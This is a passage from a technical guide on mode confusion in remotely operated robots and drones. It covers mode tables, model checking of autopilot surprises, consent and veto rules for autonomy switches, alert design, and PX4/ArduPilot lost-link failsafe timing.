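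MIT's robot had driven a car and was about to start its next task, climbing out, but the controller that worked the throttle with the robot's foot was still on. The robot fell face first onto the asphalt and broke its right arm. In its summary, the team attributed the fall to "a human programming error". In Retro Report's *Teaching Robots to Do Easy Stuff Is Still Hard*, a team member calls it "just a user error" and says that about a hundred processes were running and the team forgot to turn that one off.

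If the team started the climb believing that the throttle controller was off, they made a mode error without an indirect transition, because a mode from the previous task had stayed active. The remedy also depends on which description of the error is correct. If a programmer left the shutdown step out of a script, reviewing the script could reveal the gap, but if an operator had to remember the step under pressure, the software could block the climb until the throttle controller was off.

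The other evidence from the finals covers operator errors of all kinds. Atkeson and colleagues, who took part with a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, asked the other teams to report what had gone wrong and why, and reviewed the videos. They found that all of the top six teams made major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. MIT finished sixth, so its throttle error is probably among them. Atkeson and colleagues do not attribute the other errors to a wrong mode, so they can't be counted as mode errors. The reports were voluntary, and the teams were judging their own mistakes.

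According to these reports, hurrying caused problems for the operators, but Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that robots fell because they moved too fast. Some operators made errors even after months of practice. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest thinking the robots were the main problem and left thinking the operators were, though they also credit the operators with the robots' good performance.

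Operators also wanted to switch quickly between moving single joints, moving a hand or foot in a straight line, marking a place to grasp or step, setting values such as speed, and choosing whole tasks. Each extra level of control helps when the others fail, but it gives the operator another chance to make a mode error by sending a command meant for a different level.

Atkeson and colleagues also describe how their software estimated the forces between the robot and its surroundings, and froze the robot when it seemed to be pushing itself off balance. This gave the remote operator enough time to step in, and saved the robot from several falls, in practice and at the contest. In one case the robot had nearly pushed itself over while using a drill, and the operator recovered it manually.

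A robot that freezes gives its operator time to work out what has happened, and its failure to respond as expected is hard to miss. The robot in the French experiment kept obeying the joystick and left only when the operator let go, so an operator could easily think it was in manual mode. Freezing suits a machine that can stand still safely, but a quadcopter with a low battery cannot hover for long while its operator works out what is wrong.

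## Listing modes and transitions and checking them for surprises

A designer can find some mode surprises before anyone operates the vehicle. The designer writes one description of what the vehicle does and another of what its operator has learned to expect, then looks for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match. The designer can do this search by hand for a small system and with software for a larger one.

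### What the machine does

The first table needs one row for each mode, showing what every control does in that mode and which label appears on the screen. The rows should be divided by the rules the robot follows rather than by label, so the bridge quadcopter's return takes two rows, one for before the second battery limit and one for after it.

| Mode | What the aircraft does | Effect of the stick | Effect of the cancel button | Label |
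|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Follows the stick and drifts with the wind | Moves the aircraft | None | MANUAL |
| Position hold | Stays in place | Moves the aircraft, which then holds its new place | None | HOLD |
| Mission | Flies a stored route | None | Starts position hold | MISSION |
| Return | Flies to the launch point | A forward push speeds up the flight home | Starts position hold | RETURN |
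| Locked return | Flies to the launch point | A forward push speeds up the flight home | None | RETURN |
| Land | Descends | Shifts the landing spot | None | LAND |

The second table lists the transitions. Each has a trigger, the event that starts it, and some have a guard condition, which must be true for the trigger to have any effect. One trigger is crossing the geofence, a boundary stored in the software that the aircraft is supposed to stay inside.

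| Trigger | Guard condition | Mode before | Mode after | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator turns the mode switch | For mission, a stored route exists | Manual, hold or mission | The mode selected | New label |
| Operator presses the return button | None | Manual, hold or mission | Return | New label |
| Operator presses the cancel button | None | Mission or return | Hold | New label |
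| Battery reaches the first limit | None | Manual, hold or mission | Return | New label |
| Battery reaches the second limit | None | Any except land | Locked return | New label, or no change if it already read RETURN |
| Aircraft crosses the geofence outwards | Fence is switched on | Manual, hold or mission | Return | New label |
| Aircraft reaches the launch point | None | Return or locked return | Land | New label |

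Four of the seven triggers are not operator actions, so they cause indirect transitions. A full list would also give each failsafe's timer and its priority relative to the other failsafes.

The list of modes and transitions should come from the software, because a manual may describe it wrongly. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues compared a specification for an airliner's flight management system with a model based on a pilot's guide. The two gave different conditions for moving from cruise to an early descent, and the specification contained control modes that the display never showed. The researchers had made up much of the specification, so the mismatch shows how the check works but is not evidence of a fault in a real aircraft.

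### Running the two models side by side

The analyst next writes down the simpler model that the operator learns from the manual and training. Suppose the quadcopter's operator has learned everything in the two tables except the geofence row, perhaps because a colleague switched the fence on that morning. The quadcopter starts in position hold, inside the fence, with the stick released. The analyst then applies the same events to both models.

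| Event | Actual mode | Mode in the operator's model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Position hold | Position hold |
| Operator pushes the stick towards the fence | Position hold | Position hold |
| Aircraft crosses the fence | Return | Position hold |

The models differ after two events. To show that no shorter sequence exists, the analyst tries every possible first event. The mode switch, the return button and the two battery limits have the same effect in both models. The cancel button and the stick leave both in position hold. Only crossing the fence would make the models differ, but that cannot happen first because the aircraft starts stationary inside the fence.

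Other sequences are just as short. If the stored route runs outside the fence, the operator can select mission mode and then do nothing while the aircraft crosses the boundary and turns for home. This sequence may be harder to notice, because an aircraft on a stored route is supposed to turn by itself.

If the operator does look at the label and reads RETURN, they will consider the triggers they know and probably conclude that the battery is low. They may then press cancel to get one more photograph. Under the table's rule, the trigger is crossing the fence, so the aircraft, which has already crossed, will hold its position outside. If the programmer instead made *being* outside the fence the trigger, the software will send the aircraft home again at once, and the cancel button will seem broken. A designer who writes only "geofence: return" has not decided between these rules.

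### Six features that invite mode confusion

A designer can also check the tables for features that tend to cause trouble. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, and her colleagues identified six categories of such features in the 1990s. The robot examples here are illustrations.

| Category | Robot example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | The operator types "3" as a speed, which means metres per second outdoors and kilometres per hour indoors |
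| Inconsistent behaviour | After a "low battery" message the robot drives back by itself, but after a "weak signal" message the operator must drive it back |
| Indirect mode transition | The quadcopter turns for home because it has crossed a geofence |
| Lack of appropriate feedback | The cancel button stops working and the label stays the same |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The obstacle guard treats tall grass as a wall, and the operator cannot override it |
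| Unintended side effect | Loading a new route also erases the geofence |

Several features can occur together. In Rodriguez and colleagues' example, an airliner descends along a stored path. If it is exceeding a speed limit 750 feet above the altitude where that limit begins, the software levels the aircraft off, then resumes the descent once the speed is three knots below the limit. A message about the speed appears and later disappears, but the mode annunciator doesn't change, so the pilot has no direct indication that the software has stopped the descent. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest announcing "stop descent" and "begin descent". The transition would still be indirect, but the pilot would be less likely to miss it.

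In the same system, "ADD DRAG" tells the pilot to extend the speed brakes. "REDUCE DRAG" seems to be its opposite but calls for no action, because the software adds thrust by itself if the speed keeps falling. A diagram of the pilot's tasks shows this inconsistency.

An analyst can use the categories to find features to examine, but not to determine whether a feature will mislead anyone. Every failsafe is an indirect transition, and nobody would remove them all. Rodriguez and colleagues leave that judgement to human factors experts.

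### An autopilot that climbs past its altitude

Model checking automates the side-by-side comparison. A program starts from a system's initial state and applies every possible event, then does the same from each new state it reaches. It stops when it runs out of new states or finds a violation of a stated rule, in which case it prints the events that led there.

Rushby and colleagues applied the idea to an incident in a NASA simulator study of 22 airline crews. An MD-88 was climbing to 5,000 feet with its altitude capture armed, which should have made it level off there. As it neared that height, the autopilot switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the vertical speed wheel. This replaced the levelling-off mode with vertical speed mode, which has no altitude limit unless the capture is armed. The aircraft went through 5,000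 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The capture had armed. The captain could have been reasoning from a sensible model, in which the selected mode decides how the aircraft climbs, the capture decides where it stops, and the capture stays armed until the aircraft arrives or the pilot disarms it. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, wrote this model and a simplified autopilot as rules for a program called Murφ. The program had to check one condition in every state:

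pilot believes capture is active = (capture is armed OR autopilot is in levelling-off mode)

The equals sign means that both sides must be true or both false. Murφ found a violation in about a quarter of a second, on a 1990s desktop computer:

| Event | Autopilot's climb mode | Capture armed? | Pilot believes capture is active? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes |
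| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling-off | No | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts the vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes |

The condition still holds in the third row, because the aircraft is levelling off as the pilot expects. It fails in the last.

Leveson and Everett Palmer, the NASA researcher who had reported the incident, had already found this flaw by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the autopilot entered altitude hold. Rushby added their repair to his rules, ran the search again and found a new surprise. If the pilot selected altitude hold during the climb, the software now disarmed the capture, but in the pilot's model it stayed armed. He changed that rule, and the next search found that a second press of the capture button during levelling-off disarmed the capture, although the aircraft carried on levelling off. Rushby made the software ignore the button at that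 stage, and the search then found no disagreement in any of the seven states it could reach.

He also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. He then added a light that showed whether the capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot read it before every action. The search found no case in which the pilot's own action had an unexpected result. The assumption that the pilot always reads the light is strong, because many trained operators in the French ground-robot experiment never looked at the battery icon.

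Rushby did not know whether his rules matched the real autopilot and offered them only as a demonstration. They still show why a designer should repeat the check after every repair.

### Whether the display and manual carry enough information

Reading the label before every action would not help the quadcopter's operator tell a locked return from an ordinary one. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a test for this kind of problem. According to Bredereke and Lankenau, they model the machine and the user's mental model separately, combine them, and search for three kinds of bad state:

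- In an error state, the user believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another.
- In a blocking state, the user can cause a change that their model leaves out.
- In an augmenting state, the user expects to be able to make a change that the machine will not make.

The quadcopter enters an augmenting state at the second battery limit if the operator knows only that cancel ends a return. To test the display, the analyst takes two modes that look the same on the screen and checks whether any event affects them differently. Pressing cancel has a different effect in each of the two kinds of return, so even an attentive operator with a perfect memory couldn't predict the result from the label.

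The manual can supply information that the screen leaves out. If the screen shows the battery percentage and the manual says that cancel stops working at 15 per cent, the two together are enough to tell whether cancel will work. They aren't enough if the manual omits the limit or the screen shows only a three-bar battery icon. Degani and Heymann also devised a procedure for generating an interface and its matching manual from the model of the machine. The test checks only whether the information is available, so busy people can still misread an interface that passes.

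### The wheelchair and its expert driver

Bredereke and Lankenau tried the approach on a physical robot, the Bremen wheelchair, whose obstacle-avoidance mode can take over from its driver. They had no requirements document, so they worked out the chair's rules from its source code. They based the mental model on an interview with one expert driver, Lankenau himself, who described the chair as he understood it when driving. They wrote down his description before going back to the code, to keep its details out of his answers.

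They found one problem before running any search, because describing what the driver can see required them to state that he cannot see behind him. In a tight forward turn, the back of the chair swings outwards and may approach an obstacle there. The software then changes the chair's motion, and the driver cannot see why. They proposed a light that stays on while the software is avoiding an obstacle or steering back to the original heading.

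The search found this problem too, along with two that were new to the researchers. The first arises from delay, when the driver pushes the joystick forward and then to the right before feeling the chair respond to the first command. The researchers thought this posed little danger at 6 kilometres per hour and dealt with it by keeping the chair's reactions slow relative to the driver's senses. Video delay makes this problem worse for a remote operator.

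In the second, Lankenau believed that the wheels straightened whenever the chair stopped. He knew the chair well but had forgotten that the driver can turn them while it stands still, and may need to do so to get round an obstacle close in front. They corrected his mental model. After these changes, the search covered about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions and found no further mode confusion.

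Bredereke and Lankenau's rule for agreement is looser than Rushby's. The chair may do only what the driver's model allows, but the model may also allow things the chair never does. A driver who knows that the chair could pass an obstacle on either side is not surprised whichever side it takes. But a driver who expected nothing in particular would pass this test with any machine. Bredereke and Lankenau accept that following many possibilities at once can overwhelm a person, and they recommend that the machine signal each choice it makes.

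### Objections and replies

People's mental models differ, change from day to day and are hard to extract. An interviewee may describe one rule and act on another. Rushby argues that the aim is to find designs prone to error, so an analyst needs only a plausible model, such as the one in the training material. Bredereke and Lankenau add that a confusion found with one person's model may recur with another's. These arguments justify using the method to find faults, but a check that finds none doesn't prove the design is safe. The wheelchair result holds for one expert's corrected model, and a novice might have been confused by something else.

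A model can also have too many states for a computer to search. The quadcopter has 36 pairs of actual and believed modes. Adding the battery level in whole percentage points and 120 possible heights raises the number of combinations to 436,320, and further vehicles would multiply it again. The usual remedy is to keep only the differences that affect a transition. Using three battery ranges and two sides of the fence leaves 216 combinations. Bredereke and Lankenau could not check their detailed wheelchair model until they reduced its speed commands, which ran from −42 to 84 centimetres per second, to three values.

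A simplified model is safest when it allows more behaviours than the real system has. For example, Rushby's rules allowed the aircraft to reach its altitude before approaching it. Extra behaviours can cause false alarms, but in this kind of check they cannot hide a real surprise. Leaving out a real transition can hide one, because if the analyst and the operator both forget the geofence, their models match and the search finds nothing.

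Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson made a different criticism. They argued that the underlying problem is a "knowledge gap", in which people don't perceive enough to keep track of the mode, so avoiding mode confusion alone would not prevent crashes. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, reply that their definition already includes this case, as an event that the user senses but does not consciously register. But an analyst still needs to find out which signals people will notice, and Bredereke and Lankenau leave that to psychologists. Rushby likewise says that his method does not address excessive demands on attention.

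Later work describes the person in more detail. *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model* (Bolton and Bass, 2010) uses separate models for the person's mission, tasks, interface, automation and surroundings. This can represent more of what people do, but each added model can multiply the number of states. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a broader method of risk analysis, which covers organisations and safety culture as well as software and its users.

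Simulator trials are still necessary because test operators get distracted and misread things in ways that a short list of rules does not reproduce. But a trial can cover only a few sequences of events. The search is better at finding unlikely sequences, and once the models exist, changing a rule and repeating the search takes minutes.

### What to do with a finding

A designer who finds a disagreement has four main options: remove the mode, change the trigger, add feedback or teach the rule. It makes sense to consider them in that order because the first two can leave the operator with less to notice and remember.

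Removing the locked return would make the cancel button work throughout the flight home. The operator would have one fewer rule to learn, but could keep the aircraft flying until its battery ran out. If that risk is unacceptable, the locked return has to stay, and the display should show when the button stops working.

For the geofence, the designer could change the trigger so that the aircraft turns for home only after ten seconds outside, with a warning during that time. Feedback could be a label that gives the cause, such as "RETURN: FENCE", perhaps with a sound for an operator who is watching the video. Teaching the rule means adding the missing row to the manual and having operators practise it. This takes little effort and is often worth doing, but it is a weak remedy by itself because it relies on the operator's memory.

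Designers could instead remove the fence-triggered return and have the aircraft stop at the boundary, still in position hold. Running the two models again shows a new disagreement. The operator has learned that the stick always moves the aircraft in HOLD, but pushing it outward at the fence now does nothing. This surprise is probably milder than the first, because the aircraft stays where the operator left it, but it still needs its own row in the table and a message on the screen.

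## Choosing who may change the autonomy level and announcing the change

A transition table lists what triggers each mode change. For each change, the designer must also decide who may start it, whether the operator may stop it, and how the operator will learn of it.

### Five rules for a transition

| Rule | If the operator does not respond | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Operator commands the change | The old mode continues | Changes that depend on what the operator wants to do |
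| Software proposes and waits for consent | The old mode continues | Changes that can wait, or that give the operator work |
| Software acts unless the operator vetoes | The new mode starts after a delay | Changes that can wait for seconds but not minutes |
| Software acts and reports | The new mode starts at once | Emergencies and radio outages |
| Software acts silently | The new mode starts at once and the operator may never know | Small adjustments that leave the controls and the destination as they were |

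The rules differ most when the operator is looking at something else and misses the message. If the software needs consent, the vehicle stays in its old mode, but if the operator has only a veto, the change goes ahead. Any real change of mode makes some input work differently, so it is hard to justify leaving the change unannounced.

Urgency limits how long the software can wait for the operator. Consent and veto both need a connection that works in both directions. If video still arrives but commands don't get through, the operator can watch a countdown and press a veto button that does nothing. Chiou and colleagues see an advantage in letting software change the mode, since a person can't do so when the connection is down or when they are incapacitated. Workload matters too. A busy operator answers late, which favours letting the software act, and a report interrupts less than a question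 that needs an answer.

A rough calculation helps with the choice between consent and veto. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed change is right, *L* the cost of missing a change that was needed, and *W* the cost of making a wrong one. If an operator who notices the message always decides correctly, a veto rule does less harm than a consent rule when

p × L > (1 − p) × W

The chance of missing the message multiplies both sides, so it cancels. Suppose that a low-battery return is right nine times in ten, and that losing the aircraft is a hundred times as bad as losing a photograph. The left side is then 0.9 × 100 = 90 and the right side is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which strongly favors the veto rule. These figures are invented, but the gap is wide enough that the veto rule would still be better even if the estimates were poor. Waiting is easier to justify when the software is often wrong, for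 example when it proposes to leave a search route and follow something that may be a person.

An operator can also give consent in advance and forget it. Suppose the operator of the four vehicles tells the ground robot in the morning that it may drive on whenever it finds a clear path. In the afternoon, a colleague switches on the robot's front sensor to look at a blocked doorway. The sensor finds a gap, and the robot drives off because of the morning's permission. Designers can make such permissions expire and have the system warn anyone whose order is about to trigger one.

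### Four transitions in the running case

| Transition | Rule | Meanwhile, the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First quadcopter starts home at the first battery limit | Software acts unless the operator vetoes within ten seconds | Hovers |
| Ground robot hands its steering to the operator at a doorway | Software proposes and waits for consent | Stands still |
| Fixed-wing aircraft starts circling after losing its link | Software acts, then reports when the link returns | Does not wait |
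| Second quadcopter leaves its stored route for manual flight | Operator commands the change | Stays on the route |

The robot can hover for ten seconds at the first battery limit if that limit includes a reserve. At the second limit there may be no reserve left, so the software should act and report.

The ground robot needs the operator's consent before it hands over control, because an operator who is watching another vehicle can't steer it and nobody would be in control. The fixed-wing aircraft can't stop or request consent. Only the operator knows when the second quadcopter should go in for a closer look, though the software may still reject the command if the battery is too low.

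The designer also has to decide how control returns to the robot. In the French ground-robot experiment, letting go of the joystick gave control back to the robot's software, even if the person only meant to pause. A separate button for handing back control would prevent this but add a step.

### Experiments on who starts the switch

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* (2025), a study from Bar-Ilan University, compared switching by the operator with switching by the robot in a simulated office. Participants either drove the robot remotely or monitored it while it drove itself, and did a second task at the same time. When the robot chose the moment to switch, they worked more efficiently and had a lower workload, but were less aware of the situation than when they chose it themselves, possibly because people who must decide when to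 switch have to keep checking on the robot. The study measured participants' own perception of their awareness, so it does not establish that they would have named the wrong mode.

Chiou and colleagues added a third arrangement, in which either the operator or the software could switch modes. The software switched between manual and autonomous driving when the robot was moving towards its goal much more slowly than a route planner would expect. It did not switch if the robot was reversing, since that suggested someone was already getting it out of a tight spot. Sixteen people drove a simulated robot round a course while the experimenters sometimes disturbed its sensor and sometimes gave the operator puzzles to solve.

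| Who could switch | Average time, in seconds | Workload score | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 418.5 | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| Software only | 392.3 | 28.9 | 3.1 |
| Either | 374.2 | 33.2 | 13.6 |

The results seem to favour letting the software switch, but practice may explain much of the improvement, because the operator-only runs came from an experiment seven months earlier with the same people and course. When either side could switch, the software made an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four people it made none. These few switches do little to explain a gain of 44 seconds. Simply knowing that the software would step in may have helped by letting people concentrate on the puzzles. One participant said, "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful". An operator who thinks this way will have less reason to check whether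 the mode has changed.

A second experiment used a real robot and twelve people, who tried the arrangements in different orders so that practice would not favour any of them. The advantage disappeared, as runs averaged 328 seconds when only the operator could switch and 350 seconds when either the operator or the software could, a difference small enough to be chance. The software and the operators sometimes overrode each other.

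Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, studied whether people come to understand a robot that can change its own autonomy level. Twenty people each did five runs in a simulator. For ten of them only the operator could switch levels, and for the other ten (the mixed group) the robot could switch too. After every run they rated statements such as "I accurately perceived the robot's intentions" from 1 to 5. Averaged over all the runs, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Shared understanding rose significantly from the first run to the last in the mixed group, from 4.15 to 4.8, but the rise in the operator-only group, from 4.25 to 4.7, was not significant. Groups of ten are too small to show that the mixed group's rise of 0.65 points was really larger than the other group's 0.45.

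People in the mixed group who reported understanding the robot better also finished sooner and made fewer autonomy switches themselves. They may have switched less because they understood the robot, or they may have felt they understood it because the run had gone well.

In *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) studied requests for the operator to take over. They showed 33 people videos from a ground vehicle alongside the view from a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. In one mission, the vehicle stopped at possible obstacles and then drove on. In the other, it stopped and asked the participant to take over or let it continue. The scene ended when the participant answered, so nobody drove the vehicle.

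The requests raised participants' feeling of responsibility from 2.9 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, without a significant change in mental workload. The study compared being asked with having no say, so it can't show whether the person or the machine should start a switch. The result suggests that an occasional request need not feel burdensome, at least to someone watching one vehicle.

The thesis is more useful on how people answer. In the scenes that Andersson and Othman analysed, the path was always clear, but in half of them the drone's earlier picture showed an obstacle. Participants took over in 31.8 per cent of those scenes and in 7.6 per cent of the scenes without this conflict. The comparison is imperfect because one of the two kinds of scene without a conflict didn't include the earlier picture. Still, asking for consent is a weak safeguard if the screen shows old information beside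 the question.

People who were waiting for a question about a single vehicle took 3.6 seconds on average to answer, with a standard deviation of 3.1 seconds. An operator with four vehicles and a delayed link would need much longer, so a five-second veto window would often expire before the operator had understood the proposed change.

Neither the thesis nor the Birmingham experiments by Chiou's group tested whether operators knew which mode was active just after a switch, so they are better evidence about speed, workload and trust than about mode confusion.

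### What an announcement must say

An operator who learns of a change needs to know what changed, why, what the vehicle will do next and what they can still do about it. At the bridge, the screen showed only the word RETURN. A fuller message could read:

**Quadcopter 1 going home: battery 30%. Will climb, fly to launch point and land. Stick won't stop it. Press CANCEL to stay (until 15%).**

The vehicle's name comes first because the operator has four vehicles. Stating the cause helps the operator judge whether to object, since a low battery is a better reason to leave than a fence that a colleague set too close. The next steps explain why the pier is about to leave the picture. The last two sentences address the operator's actual error, which was pushing the stick.

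Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, designed messages of this kind for a screen that shows several drones. Each message initially gave the event, the drone's response and the reason for it. For example, a drone that detects mist flies lower and slower to see better. Buttons in the message box let the operator acknowledge the behaviour, suspend it or change its settings. After trying the design on students, they added the video frames that had led to the decision, so that the operator could check it without searching the screen. In one test video, a drone had mistaken a ball for a person and begun to follow it, an error that a written reason alone would have repeated.

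The software in the Birmingham experiments announced every switch with an alarm, a spoken phrase naming the new autonomy level and a notice on the screen, but it did not give the reason for the switch. Chiou and colleagues suggest that giving the reason would make handovers smoother. They also propose letting the operator and the software negotiate, so that the operator could refuse a handover in the middle of a manoeuvre, or the software could insist on one in a critical situation. They did not test either idea.

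An announcement that arrives late, for example after an outage, should also give the time of the change, as in "circling since 14:02" rather than just "circling". Several participants in the Chalmers thesis did not know how old the drone's picture was, and one asked for the screen to show the time difference.

A written specification should make the mode-change announcement a separate requirement from the status display. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) note in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* that NASA's standard for human-system design has one kind of requirement for showing the automation's status and another for notifying people of a mode change. A label that always shows the current mode meets only the status requirement.

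### Sight, sound and touch

A visual signal can carry all the details, but it competes with the video for the operator's attention, as the signals in the French experiment did. A sound reaches an operator who is looking elsewhere, and a spoken alert can include both the vehicle and the mode. But control rooms are noisy, and one alert can drown out another.

Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008), in *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, describe such a case from an earlier study by two of them. A continuous sound indicated how far an aircraft had drifted off course, and short beeps signaled that an aircraft would reach its target late. When both were in use, operators reacted slowly to the late arrivals, probably because the continuous sound drowned out the beeps.

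Tactile cues avoid both problems. Donmez and colleagues cite an experiment by Sklar and Sarter (1999) on mode transitions in an automated cockpit. Pilots detected more transitions and responded faster with a tactile cue, alone or combined with a visual one, than with a visual cue alone. Donmez and colleagues also cite a comparison of 43 studies. Adding sound to a visual display helped most with a single task and moderate workload, while adding touch helped most with several tasks and high workload, which is closer to the situation of an operator with four vehicles.

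A pilot study tested two tactile signals on people supervising four simulated aircraft. A wristband vibrated when an aircraft left its course, and a vest inflated when one was going to be late. People reacted faster to course deviations when the vibration was continuous and grew with the error. They dealt better with late arrivals when the vest inflated once, for two seconds. A mode change, like a late-arrival warning, happens at one moment, so a short pulse seems the better way to announce it. This conclusion is tentative because only twelve people supplied usable data, most participants belonged to the researchers' laboratory, and the study didn't compare touch with sound.

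A buzz on the wrist can't easily convey which of four vehicles has changed or what it will do. A practical alert uses a buzz or short sound to make the operator look up and text to explain the change. The text has to stay on the screen until the operator has dealt with it, because the operator may need a few seconds to finish another task before reading it.

### Removing the picture the operator is fixed on

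Another way to reach an operator who is absorbed in the video is to take the video away. The laboratory behind the French experiment tried this with the same robot and the same low-battery event. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, reasoned that adding another alarm does little for people who can't pull their attention away from what they are doing. Their countermeasure ran for seven seconds, during which the robot stood still:

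1. The video disappeared for one second.
2. An explanation of the robot's behaviour took its place for three seconds.
3. The video came back with the explanation on top of it for another three seconds.

The researchers randomly assigned 23 people to two groups. Eight of the twelve who had only the ordinary signals kept trying to identify the target. All eleven who had the countermeasure noticed the battery failure, and ten let the robot go home. The eleventh continued because they believed enough power remained. By Fisher's exact test, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred such experiments.

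| Measure after the battery event | Ordinary signals | With the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| People who kept trying to identify the target | 8 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
| Share of viewing time spent on the video | 91 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Average number of areas looked at, out of nine | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| Average heart rate above resting level, in beats per minute | 11.5 | 1.6 |

The first row is the strongest evidence. As in the original experiment, the other measures partly follow from what people chose to do.

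It is less clear which part of the countermeasure worked, because Dehais and colleagues did not test the blank screen, the written explanation and the halt separately. A clear message over a running video might have worked equally well. The eye-tracking data provide some evidence that the blank screen helped. During the first second, before the explanation appeared, nine of the eleven people looked away from the empty video area. Five of them looked at the battery icon and three at the strip showing the mission stage, where the ordinary signals were.

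In the experiment, the countermeasure started together with a real failure and the robot could safely stop, but neither is certain in practice. If the software blanks the picture by mistake while someone is steering past an obstacle, it may cause the accident it was meant to prevent. Dehais and colleagues call the method a last option, for serious hazards such as a threatened collision and only after ordinary alerts have failed. For the quadcopter at the pier, the software would have to establish a stable hover before it hid the picture. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop, so a message over the live video would be safer.

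The countermeasure can inform people but can't make them agree. In an earlier flight-simulator experiment by the same laboratory, two of thirteen pilots who received a similar countermeasure continued a landing they knew was dangerous.

### Missed changes and too many alerts

Announcing every change with a buzz, a spoken phrase and a full explanation would leave the operator little time for anything else. If each of four vehicles changed mode 43 times, as the simulated airliners did on average between Amsterdam and London, the operator would get 172 announcements.

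Agrawal and Cleland-Huang showed 26 students recordings of missions with several drones. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check them all. The redesigned screen gave a full explanation only when the drone's confidence in its own decision was low. Otherwise, a coloured border showed that the drone was acting by itself.

The software's confidence is a poor guide to which mode changes deserve attention. It can be confident but wrong, for example when a ball looks like a person, or confident and right about something the operator urgently needs to know, such as a low battery. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang also recommend giving priority to behaviour that could endanger the mission, which is a better test. For mode confusion, a designer can add a more specific test of whether the operator's next likely input would now do the wrong thing. The quadcopter's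 return meets this test because of the operator's likely stick input. A drone flying slightly slower in mist does not, so a border is enough to announce that change.

False alarms also use up attention. Operators who get many unnecessary requests to take over come to expect that most requests are unnecessary. Designers can send fewer messages by combining those with a common cause, so that the operator gets one announcement when three vehicles slow down in the same rain.

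They can also make the signal stronger only when the operator seems to have missed it. At the bridge, the first battery limit would trigger a short pulse on the wrist and the full text. If the operator then pushed the stick forward, a voice would say "Quadcopter 1 is going home". An operator who wanted the aircraft to stay at the pier and knew it was returning would not push the stick that way. The software would put the message over the video only if the operator kept pushing. This sequence is a proposal and would need testing with operators, but it reserves the most intrusive signals for when there is some evidence of confusion.

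## Setting lost-link and other failsafe behaviour

When an operator loses the link to a vehicle, the vehicle follows the settings the crew chose before launch. An operator who misremembers those settings may misjudge what the vehicle is doing throughout the outage.

### The first fifteen seconds

PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source autopilot programs for drones, model-sized aeroplanes and ground vehicles. In this example, the second quadcopter is flying a stored route at 10 metres per second when it loses its data link to the ground control station. The crew has set it to return to its launch point if that happens. The timing below uses the default delays in PX4's *Parameter Reference* and ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*.

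| Seconds since the last valid message | With PX4 | With ArduPilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flies the route | Flies the route |
| 5 | Flies the route | Starts the return |
| 10 | Stops and hovers | Returning |
| 15 | Starts the return | Returning |

An aircraft running PX4 flies another 100 metres of its route before responding to a lost link. It then hovers for five seconds, which, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, gives the user time to notice and override the failsafe. The user can override it only if a command can still reach the aircraft, over a second radio or a link that has recovered.

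The timeout matters more in manual flight. If PX4 loses the signal from the sticks, it keeps using the last stick position until the timeout expires, so an aircraft that was being flown forward continues forward. A short timeout limits this, but it also triggers a failsafe every time the signal drops briefly.

ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes a two-stage failsafe for aeroplanes that handles an intermittent manual-control radio link. After a short loss, the aircraft circles by default, which may turn its antenna back towards the operator. If the loss continues, the aircraft flies home.

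### When the link comes back

If the signal returns while the aeroplane is circling, the aeroplane goes back to its previous mode, but if it has already started for home, it continues home. An operator who doesn't know how long the outage lasted can't tell which to expect.

If an outage lasts long enough to trigger the failsafe, ArduPilot's quadcopters stay in the failsafe mode after the link returns. Suppose the link drops while the operator's mode switch is set to "loiter", ArduPilot's name for holding position. When the link returns, the switch still points to loiter, the last mode the operator asked for, but the aircraft is flying home. To make it loiter again, the operator has to move the switch to another position and back, or command the mode from the ground station.

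Moving the switch during the outage causes a different surprise. On the aeroplane version, the aircraft enters the newly selected mode once the signal returns. An operator who tries several positions to see if anything works has therefore selected a mode that the aircraft may enter a minute later.

### Which link has failed

Many small aircraft have two radio links. One carries stick movements from a handheld transmitter. The other, the data link, carries commands up to the aircraft and telemetry (such as position, battery level and mode) down to the ground station. Either direction of the data link can fail on its own. PX4 and ArduPilot have separate failsafes for the two links.

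| What fails | What the aircraft does | What the operator notices |
|---|---|---|
| Stick radio | Starts the stick-radio failsafe | The stick does nothing, but the screen works |
| Data link, upwards only | Starts the data-link failsafe | The screen shows the new mode, but buttons do nothing |
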